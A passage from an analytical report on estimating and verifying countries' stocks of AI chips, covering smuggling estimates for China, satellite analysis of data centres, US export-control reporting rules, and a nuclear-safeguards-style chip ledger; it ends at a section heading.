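Epoch equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American smuggling prosecution with about 141,000 H100e. At that rate, the $3.2 billion gap would be very roughly 180,000 H100e, assuming that all the missing servers held a similar mix of AI chips.

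The Malaysian case also shows that smuggled chips can appear in customs data. Bringing these chips into China breaks American law, but Chinese law does not forbid their sale, and China's customs office evidently recorded many of the servers. The 10 percent share that Epoch estimates for China from customs data may therefore already include some smuggled chips, and adding a separate smuggling estimate could count them twice.

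### From satellite images and permits

A large data centre is hard to hide because its chips turn all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists argues that permits and company statements are not enough on their own and that images add independent verification. Images can also correct an owner's claims. xAI had announced that its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee had reached 1 gigawatt, but in January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling (*Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*).

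Epoch's most detailed Chinese case is a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Its analysts counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and from that how much power the buildings could use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, gives the result as 286 megawatts for four buildings. The site's electrical substation, which could supply 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which could supply 230, offered a check.

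The images also help to date the site. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. From such smears, and from condensed vapour and parked cars, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the opening of each building:

| Image date | Buildings judged to be running | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 H100e |
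| 12 May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 H100e |
| 18 August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 H100e |

The estimate doubled in about three months, so the date of the last image matters as much as its quality. In March the second building had cooling towers, but Epoch did not count it because there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. Epoch expects the fourth building to start running around the end of December 2026, which would bring the site to 104,000 H100e.

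The step from megawatts to chips is weaker because the pictures do not show which chips are inside. Epoch infers them from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation, and estimates about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. According to a SemiAnalysis estimate repeated by Xataka, Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power. If the three buildings held those chips instead, the same power would support about 200,000 H100e. Since the chip type comes from sales data, the study is not an independent test of Epoch's estimate of how many chips Huawei sells.

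Epoch AI also has to assume how full the racks are. It uses 76 percent, the reported occupancy of the wider Horinger development zone. With full racks, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e.

Images show where chips are more reliably than who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), ByteDance only "possibly" owns and uses the chips at a larger site in the same region, with 123,000 H100e. This uncertainty doesn't affect a count by location.

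At its launch, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American data centres with about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's compute, according to *AI data centers*. More than half of the world's compute is still missing from the database, so adding up a country's known sites gives a minimum for its stock. The gap is probably widest in China. The Federal Reserve treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems, and its staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

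Epoch AI groups buildings into one site when they share a hardware owner or an operator, and the buildings usually stand within 10 kilometres of each other. A declaration that listed buildings one by one would need regrouping before anyone could compare it with Epoch's data.

### Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips may cause errors in any estimate of China's stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways and compares the results.

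The diversion estimate starts from public allegations, mostly in American indictments and press investigations, that about 282,000 H100e of chips left the legal trade. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases, a prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch first reduces the total, because allegations can be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, for instance, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted, but explicitly say only that $510 million of them arrived in China. Epoch counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

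Epoch then scales the figure up to account for undiscovered smuggling. The main text of its report assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 percent, while a note gives the range as 10 to 60 percent, with almost the same median. If confirmed cases came to 100,000 H100e, the true total would be 1 million at a 10 percent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 percent. No one has measured the detection rate for chips, and Epoch chose its median partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 percent. The diversion estimate comes to 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

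The resale estimate starts with sellers inside China, where reporters have found dozens. Epoch estimates that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It multiplies these numbers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which is extremely uncertain and could be anywhere from 204 to 12,000. Epoch then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, which it assumes are about a fifth of the total. The result is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

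Epoch combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion because it rests on specific cases. The result is 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would be a secondary source of Chinese compute at the low end of that interval, but would have supplied more than all legal channels combined at the high end.

The combined interval is narrower than either original because the blend assumes that errors in the two estimates are likely to offset each other. That assumption is only partly justified, because five small cases appear in both sets of evidence and some of the chips that reporters saw for sale may be the same ones named in the Supermicro indictment. A cautious auditor would keep the wider range, from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

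Other estimates are of limited help as a check because the estimates share many assumptions with each other. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The analyst Aqib Zakaria extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch's resale estimate also borrows from CNAS. The three results fall within each other's intervals. Epoch's total is 23 percent higher than Zakaria's in chips and 47 percent higher in H100e, mostly because Epoch thinks that more of the smuggled chips were new models.

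### What the estimates say about China

By the end of 2025, China had legally imported or produced about 1.2 million H100e, judging by the comparisons in Epoch AI's smuggling report. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would bring the total to nearly 1.9 million, or about 9 percent of the world's compute. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The figure for Chinese-made chips relies on analysts and press reports, and it assumes that Huawei has sold everything it makes.

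These figures exclude computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is why other estimates are higher. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates that included this rented computing as well as chips in China. One of them, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity to reach about 2.8 million H100e. More than a third of that was rented, so fewer than 1.9 million H100e were in China, close to Epoch's figure for a few months earlier.

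The next day, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* instead estimated the stock from the number of chips China's AI services would need. It estimated that running chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar work takes 237,000 H100e operating continuously. Because chips that run models are busy only about 55 percent of the time, the number rises to about 431,000. Training new models needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The analysis then assumed that only 20 percent of China's whole fleet is operating at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a total stock of 2.8 million H100e.

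The match is weak support for the first estimate, though it is striking because the two ChinaTalk authors did not compare numbers until they had finished. Four-fifths of the second estimate consists of chips that nobody observed, and their number comes entirely from the assumed 20 percent. The author's own range for that figure is 10 to 30 percent, which would put China's stock between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

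In November 2026 a new ChinaTalk model put rented computing at roughly a fifth of China's supply, down from a little over a third. The amount rented had probably grown, though, from about a million H100e to roughly 1.2 million. The share fell because the estimate of China's total supply rose from 2.8 million H100e to somewhere near 6 million. Some of that rise reflects new chips and some the new model, and the published figures do not separate the two. ChinaTalk calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

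Renting matters more for training leading models, where rented chips make up about a third of the compute China could use, because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. Most of the foreign capacity that ChinaTalk can identify is at three sites in Johor, and it infers who uses them from indirect evidence. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk is probably right that this is ByteDance, but if not, its estimate of Chinese use would drop sharply.

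The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on contracts of five to seven years. A Chinese company could therefore use a chip in Malaysia for most of its working life without owning it, and the chip would appear in customs data as part of Malaysia's stock. Chips that a Chinese firm rents in Virginia likewise count toward the American 72 percent, and according to ChinaTalk the November export rule does not cover such rentals.

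Estimates of use can be much better for American AI developers. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converted to 1.74 million H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on rented computing gave 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. Still, both start from figures about the company itself, whereas ChinaTalk had to guess at the equivalent figures for China.

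The main estimates for China look like this:

| Source | What the figure covers | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers in China | March 2025 | About 15 percent of the computing power in the dataset |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia chips sold to mainland customers through official channels | End of 2025 | 400,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | All legal imports and domestic production | End of 2025 | About 1.2 million H100e |
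| Epoch AI | Smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 660,000 H100e |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China and chips rented abroad | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, from customs and production data | October 2026 | About 10 percent of the world's compute |
| ChinaTalk | Chips rented abroad | November 2026 | About 1.2 million H100e |

Most of these rows cannot be added together. The April total from ChinaTalk already includes smuggled chips, so adding Epoch's 660,000 would count them twice. Adding the rented chips of November 2026 to the domestic stock of December 2025 would not give the total for any single date. The percentages are not directly comparable either, because the 15 percent comes from an incomplete list of supercomputers and predates much of the American building boom.

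### Government and military chips

These estimates cannot distinguish a government's own chips from others in the country. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies as a group. If Huawei sold a thousand chips to the army, and Epoch's estimate of total production is right, the Chinese total would include them, but they could not be told apart from a thousand sold to a bank. Chips from a production line unknown to outsiders would not appear at all.

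American government chips are just as hard to find in Epoch's data. AMD's MI300A is mainly for scientific computing, including at the US national laboratories, and Epoch puts all MI300As in "Other", along with the chips of dozens of private cloud companies. Epoch therefore gives no separate count even for machines that the government openly runs.

Other kinds of evidence show that armed forces use AI but not how many chips they have. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examined procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The documents include requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek, but they don't reveal how many chips will run those models. The chips may not belong to the military, since a unit could run a model on a commercial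 cloud. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

Customs data list the importer of a chip, who may not be the final user, and they leave out chips made domestically. Satellite images can show a military data centre if it is large enough and its cooling equipment is above ground, but they may not show who is using the building.

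Chips that a government holds in storage for an emergency would be even harder to find. They use no power, so they give off no heat for a satellite to detect, and no customer pays to use them. The only traces outside the warehouse would be the original sale and, for imported chips, a customs entry, neither of which would show that the government had set the chips aside.

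## What must be reported today, and to whom

A government could find out about every chip on its territory, including those in storage, by requiring owners to report them. Neither the United States nor the European Union does this. Existing reports serve other purposes, such as enforcing export controls, tracking the energy that data centres use and informing investors. An auditor can still use them if she knows who files each report, which chips it leaves out and whether anyone checks it.

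### The American proposal of 2024

The United States came closest to a general reporting duty in 2024. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to require anyone who possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published a draft rule the following September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

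Under the draft, the owner of a cluster would have to email BIS every quarter if the cluster could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. Anyone planning to acquire such a cluster within six months would have to do the same. BIS would then send questions, and the owner would have 30 days to answer.

The draft did not specify a number format, so its limit could mean about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or about 100,000 at 16 bits. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, exceeded the limit in either format, but the owner of a cluster of 70,000 H100s could not have told from the draft whether to report it. The limit also applied to each cluster separately, so a cloud company with ten unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s would have owned twice as many chips as Colossus had and reported none.

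The questions were a bigger problem for an audit than the limit. The specific topics that the draft required BIS to cover all concerned AI models: how a company trained them, who held the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and how the models did in safety tests. BIS could have added questions about how much hardware there was and where, as the executive order intended, but the draft did not require it to.

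The duty would have applied to American citizens and residents and to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It would have covered a US company's cluster in Norway and a cluster in Texas owned by a foreign firm's American subsidiary. The total would therefore have measured neither the compute Americans own nor the compute located in the United States. The definition covered universities and research centres but did not mention government agencies.

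BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the limits. Their answers would have been confidential under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information from industry and forbids its publication unless secrecy would harm national defence. The Act also allows officials to inspect premises and take testimony under oath, but the draft provided only for written questions and for a new submission within 14 days if an answer was incomplete. BIS would therefore have detected missing answers more easily than false ones.

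The new administration revoked the executive order in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026), and BIS never finalized the rule. BIS may still hold some figures from a compulsory survey it sent to AI developers in January 2024. A later president could probably revive the scheme while the Defense Production Act remains in force, because the Act provides the power to demand the information.

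### Reports under the rule of November 2026

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has a much narrower purpose. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad and smugglers from moving chips through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to AI chips as "super intelligence" semiconductors, a term from a recent executive order. The rule is "interim final", meaning it already applies while BIS collects comments until mid-January 2027.

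It creates several kinds of record:

| Record | Who makes it | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Sellers to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | The buyer, the chips and their purpose | BIS |
| Monthly report | Sellers to American-owned buyers in those five countries | Buyer and parent company, destination, end users, model, TPP, quantity, date | BIS |
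| Exemption report | Anyone who relies on the exemption for recommender systems | Chinese company's name, TPP supplied, checks made | BIS |
| Customer checks | Foreign data centres | Who the customers are and who owns or controls them | The chip seller, and BIS if it asks |
| Notice of the rule | Sellers who need no licence | Uses that would require a licence later | The buyer, with a record kept by the seller |

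The monthly reports come closest to what an auditor needs. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller that ships to an American-owned buyer in the five countries can skip the licence if it files a report by the first business day of the following month. The report must give each product's stock-keeping number and TPP. The stock-keeping number is more dependable, because published TPP figures for the same chip can differ. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B300 at 54,000, while the speed on SemiAnalysis's list implies 60,000. An auditor who knows the model and quantity can redo the calculation herself.

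Outside the five countries, the rule also requires sellers to have a licence for the United Arab Emirates unless everyone in the transaction has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

#### Finding out who uses the chips

The control on rented computing applies worldwide, except in the United States, once a data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS adds up separate sites if a network joins them into one pool. An operator with ten unconnected sites, each renting 700 H100s to Chinese customers, would stay under the limit at each, so BIS would receive no report about the 7,000 chips.

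BIS relies on chip sellers to find out who a data centre's customers are. A seller has to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives sellers a strong reason to ask, but the answers stay in their files until BIS requests them, so the rule doesn't automatically give the government a list of who rents what.

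The control exempts computing power that a Chinese company uses only for a commercial recommender system, which is software that ranks or suggests products, videos and other content. Anyone relying on this exemption must tell BIS the company's name and the TPP it receives. If DayOne's largest customer in Johor is ByteDance, and ByteDance uses some of those chips only to choose which videos to show, BIS will receive a figure for part of the compute that outside analysts have had to guess at. It is hard to check that chips are used only for recommendations, because the same chips can also train a language model, and BIS would need the data centre's logs to see what they were used for. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exemption could make it a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through".

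Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Their applications should give BIS a one-time picture of the existing rental market, at least from operators who comply. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred additional applications a year under the rule as a whole.

BIS also invites companies to report past violations. It now argues that a 2023 control always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company was the main user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It asks companies that read the control more narrowly to disclose what they did. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats this history as open to dispute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing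 capacity was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it that power. If a court sides with the earlier advice, BIS could lose the exemption reports and the data centre licences. The monthly reports are probably safer, because they concern physical shipments.

#### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not cover chips installed in the United States, including those that Chinese companies rent there, because they have not been exported. The data centre control also excludes high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, according to Morrison Foerster. A country could therefore stockpile this memory without it appearing in these records.

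The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under which sellers would have had to report far more shipments. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Even under an exception for smaller orders, sellers would have had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to the legal site JD Supra. That is about 200 H100s.

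Another rule from January 2025 remains in force, in a stricter form. It requires TSMC and other contract chipmakers to check new customers and report some of their transactions. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the aim is to catch customers who might divert chips in breach of US export controls. The reports could alert BIS to a suspicious order before any chips are made, but they cover newer customers, not Nvidia's much larger orders.

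### The licensing records that Congress published

Licence files are normally secret, but on 19 November 2026, the day the new rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some of them. Its chairman, Brian Mast, used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the committee release licence information if withholding it would be contrary to the national interest, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

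The files exist because the sellers, Nvidia and AMD, have to apply to BIS for a license for each Chinese customer. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X, at 20,919 TPP, is just under the limit. Applicants also have to meet other conditions, including one on supply to American customers.

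By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips in 21 applications, out of 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Those four are the companies on the Pentagon's list, and they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. The other 608,000 were for buyers the committee did not single out.

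To convert these approvals to H100e, an auditor needs to know how many of the chips were H200s, because at 8 bits an H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as about 1.3. Depending on the mix, the total is between 880,000 and 1.16 million H100e. Epoch's figure for everything China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025 was about 1.2 million, so counting the approvals as deliveries would have raised China's recorded legal stock by at least 70 percent before the first sizeable shipment arrived.

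Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that by May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s and none had received any. The licence records, however recent, could not have shown that no chips had been delivered unless BIS also recorded shipments against each licence.

The files are more useful for distinguishing ownership from location, because they list the buyer and the destination separately. ChinaTalk found that ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without a decision. Had those chips shipped, the files alone would have been enough to show that they were Chinese-owned and located in Southeast Asia.

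The records also show how little checking had been done. Nvidia's licence applications named New Matrix, whose registered building was empty, and Maginfra, whose office was also empty. Mast calls both companies fakes and fronts for smuggling. Reporters raised the problem after one visit to each address. BIS examines licence applications more closely than any other reports, so there is little reason to assume that officials check the monthly reports any better.

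### Two bills in the defence package

Congress may soon add two sources of information. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defence bill, the last approval they needed to enter the package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the text, voted on the package or sent it to the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass, but the chip measures could still be removed. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, got a chip measure removed from that year's bill.

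The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, but would not prescribe a technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, lists regular on-site audits as one option for sites without an internet connection. It explains that companies would have to prove where their chips are, instead of the government having to find them. At present, BIS usually learns about a missing chip from a prosecutor or a journalist.

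Like the November rule, the Act would leave a large gap in a national total because it would not require tracking of chips that stay in the United States, where Epoch places 72 percent of the world's recent AI compute. Its coverage would also depend heavily on how the final text treats chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in a third country. Unless the Act also covers chips already sold, it would provide good data on new exports but very little on earlier ones.

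Nvidia used to argue, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This requirement could produce a register faster than the Act would. But Nvidia would hold the record of chips it had sold, and the requirement covers only part of its market.

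The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress regular information about chip sales to China and other adversaries. The version that Mast introduced in December 2025 required the administration to notify Congress of planned sales of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). This is a low threshold, since the H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed. The House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. It would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, much as it can for arms sales, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The version in the defence package also bars the sale of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

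If the notice requirement is in the final text, members of Congress would see planned sales as they arise, without needing a chairman willing to publish old files. The notices would still cover sales that might not go through. On the same January day, the committee voted 47 to 0 for a separate bill to commission a report on China's AI capabilities. That report would be closer to an estimate of a rival's stock, but it would depend on the same outside evidence that Epoch and ChinaTalk use.

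### Energy reports in Europe and computing totals in China

The European Union collects figures on data centres for energy policy. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment must report to a European database each year. They report installed power, energy and water use, and the reuse of waste heat, among other things. The public can see totals for each member state and for the Union, but not figures for individual sites.

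The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to cover small AI clusters. At the 1,472 watts per chip that CoreWeave's new equipment averaged in 2024, 500 kilowatts would run about 340 chips. If those were H100s, they would be less than half the number that triggers the American limit on rented computing. But operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have or which models. A member state with 100 megawatts of IT equipment could have 68,000 H100s, or none if its data centres run only websites and office software. Operators supply the figures themselves, and data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

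In April 2025, the European Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the Union's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The energy database could be the starting point for measuring that growth in megawatts. It could not show whether the Union's share of AI compute had grown, because a site can replace A100s with B200s and multiply its computing power without drawing much more electricity.

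China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", meaning the capacity for AI, in exaFLOPS (billion billion operations a second). It reported 90 exaFLOPS for the end of 2024 and 788 for the middle of 2025. A real increase of almost ninefold in six months is not plausible because outside estimates of growth are far lower, so most of the jump probably reflects a change in the number format or counting method. If the second figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the capacity of about 800,000 H100s.

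Official bodies have disagreed about the total before. For 2022, the ministry put China's total computing power, for AI and all other uses, at 180 exaFLOPS. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the same ministry, put it at 302 exaFLOPS, based largely on the number of servers sold over several years. A count of equipment in operating data centres will be lower than a count of everything sold, which includes servers in offices, in storage or already scrapped. Neither figure came with a list of chips by model and owner, so outsiders could not reconcile the two or tell how many of the machines the state owned.

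### International proposals

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has been working on the problem for several years. Its 2023 blueprint for national AI computing capacity found that governments lacked the data to plan with. Later OECD work recorded where the big public cloud providers rent out AI chips. These records can show that a country has no such service on its territory, but they are little help in estimating how much compute a country has because, as Prabhakar and colleagues caution, the presence of a cloud region does not reveal the number of accelerators in it.

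Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, without deadlines. Those promises concern models and their behaviour. A later version that covered hardware would still miss most of the world's chips unless more parties joined, because the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, one of the largest owners of AI compute.

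Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Governments would have to negotiate any duty to declare compute as part of that framework. To do so, they would first need to decide whether a state declares the chips on its soil or those its companies own, which they have not had to decide for any existing report.

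### What companies tell investors

Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and their managers can face penalties if the accounts mislead. No government report on compute has all three features: publication, auditing and penalties for misleading statements. Most of Epoch's estimates start from company accounts, which also expose errors in other records. For example, Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 work out at some 90,000 H200s, about a tenth of what Washington had approved for Nvidia and AMD together by May. The licence files alone would not have shown this.

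But accountants check a company's finances and do not certify how many chips it has or where it keeps them. A company that volunteers a chip count can stop publishing it, as CoreWeave did after 2024. American accounting rules also require a company to disclose when a single customer brings in 10 percent or more of its revenue, but the company need not name the customer. Investors can see that a data centre firm such as DayOne depends on one tenant, but they have to guess who it is.

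Company accounts also combine holdings across countries. Microsoft's figures cover its data centres in Europe and Asia as well as those in the United States, so an auditor cannot use them to work out how much hardware is in the United States. Companies without outside shareholders may publish nothing, and defence ministries have no investors to report to.

### Could anyone add the reports up?

| Source | Basis of the count | Which stocks it covers | Public? | Government and military chips |
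|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licences and monthly reports | Buyer and location | New deliveries to China, the five added countries and some others | No, apart from the House release | Foreign state buyers may appear, American ones do not |
| US control on rented computing | Use | More than about 760 H100s serving Chinese and other embargoed companies outside the US | No | Only if a state-linked company rents them |
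| EU energy database | Location | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more, in energy terms | Totals only | Defence-only sites exempt |
| China's official total | Location | All computing the ministry counts | One figure | Not shown separately |
| Company accounts | Ownership or sales | Listed companies, mostly in money | Yes | No separate count |

China is the only one of these countries with an official total for computing power, and outsiders cannot check it. Prabhakar and colleagues compared eight jurisdictions and found that companies rarely publish complete inventories. They listed individual facilities and commitments instead of national totals.

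Malaysia is the best candidate for a new national total. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have had to get a licence or file a monthly report to send controlled chips there, so the Commerce Department can compile a list of new arrivals by model, buyer and date. The list would omit chips that were already in Johor, but their share of the total would shrink as new ones arrived. If Malaysia's stock grew 2.6 times a year, the world's recent pace, the older chips would make up 38 percent of its computing power after one year and 15 percent after two. The list would also leave out smuggled chips and most Chinese-made ones, and Malaysia would have no right to see it.

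The United States could not build the same list for its own territory. Export reports and the bills in the defence package cover only chips that leave the country, and the 2024 proposal is no longer going ahead. Although the United States has the most compute of any country, it therefore has to estimate its own stock largely as outsiders do, from company accounts and sales.

State holdings are best documented when a government wants people to use them. Japan reports that its ABCI 3.0 supercomputer has 6,128 H200s and a peak of 6.22 exaFLOPS at 16 bits, as Prabhakar and colleagues record. Anyone can check that the two numbers roughly agree, since 6,128 chips at 989 trillion operations a second come to 6.06 exaFLOPS. Singapore's equivalent is a public commitment of S$270 million to its National Supercomputing Centre and related training, and nobody can work out a number of chips from that.

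A government that buys chips for an emergency has no such reason to publish. If it bought them through an American-owned company in one of the five added countries, the monthly report would give BIS the buyer, model, quantity and date of sale. The form has no field for whether the chips went into a working data centre or a warehouse.

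## Checking a declared stock

If a government declared its AI chips, including those in its warehouses, someone would have to check whether the listed chips exist. Nuclear inspectors have checked declarations of plutonium and uranium for decades, and most of their method works for chips.

### From plutonium to processors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, relies on ledgers that record the nuclear material entering and leaving each plant. About once a year the operator stops moving material and measures everything on the site, and inspectors check the measurements. They then calculate what the IAEA calls material unaccounted for (MUF):

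MUF = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − physical count

The part in brackets is the book stock, the amount that should be there according to the ledger. In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or a powder, MUF is almost never zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and filters. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the books could be wrong by 80 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether a gap is too large to be measurement error.

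Reactor fuel is easier to check because it comes in assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count. AI chips are more like fuel assemblies than powder. A gap of even one chip means either that the chip has gone or that someone made a mistake in the records. The equation for chips is:

Chips unaccounted for = (chips at the last count + chips received − chips removed) − chips found

"Chips removed" covers sales, exports, returns to the manufacturer and scrap. An auditor should ask for evidence of each, because a holder could hide a diversion by recording the diverted chips as scrap. All the numbers must also refer to the same moment. If the holder is moving servers between sites on the day of the count, an inspector could miss them or count them twice.

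Auditors have to do the sum separately for each chip model. Suppose the country with 35,000 chips from the earlier example buys 3,000 B200s, exports 500 H200s and reports scrapping 2,000 A100s over the next year.

| Model | Last count | Received | Removed | Should be there | Found | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 20,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 18,300 | −300 |
| H200 | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 0 |
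| B200 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
| Total | 35,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 35,500 | 35,400 | 100 |

The total is short by only 100 chips because 400 B200s are missing and 300 old A100s, which the ledger lists as scrap, are still there. The missing B200s have the computing power of about 900 H100s, but a shortfall of 100 chips looks like a clerical error. A holder could hide missing chips this way by keeping obsolete ones in the racks.

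### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

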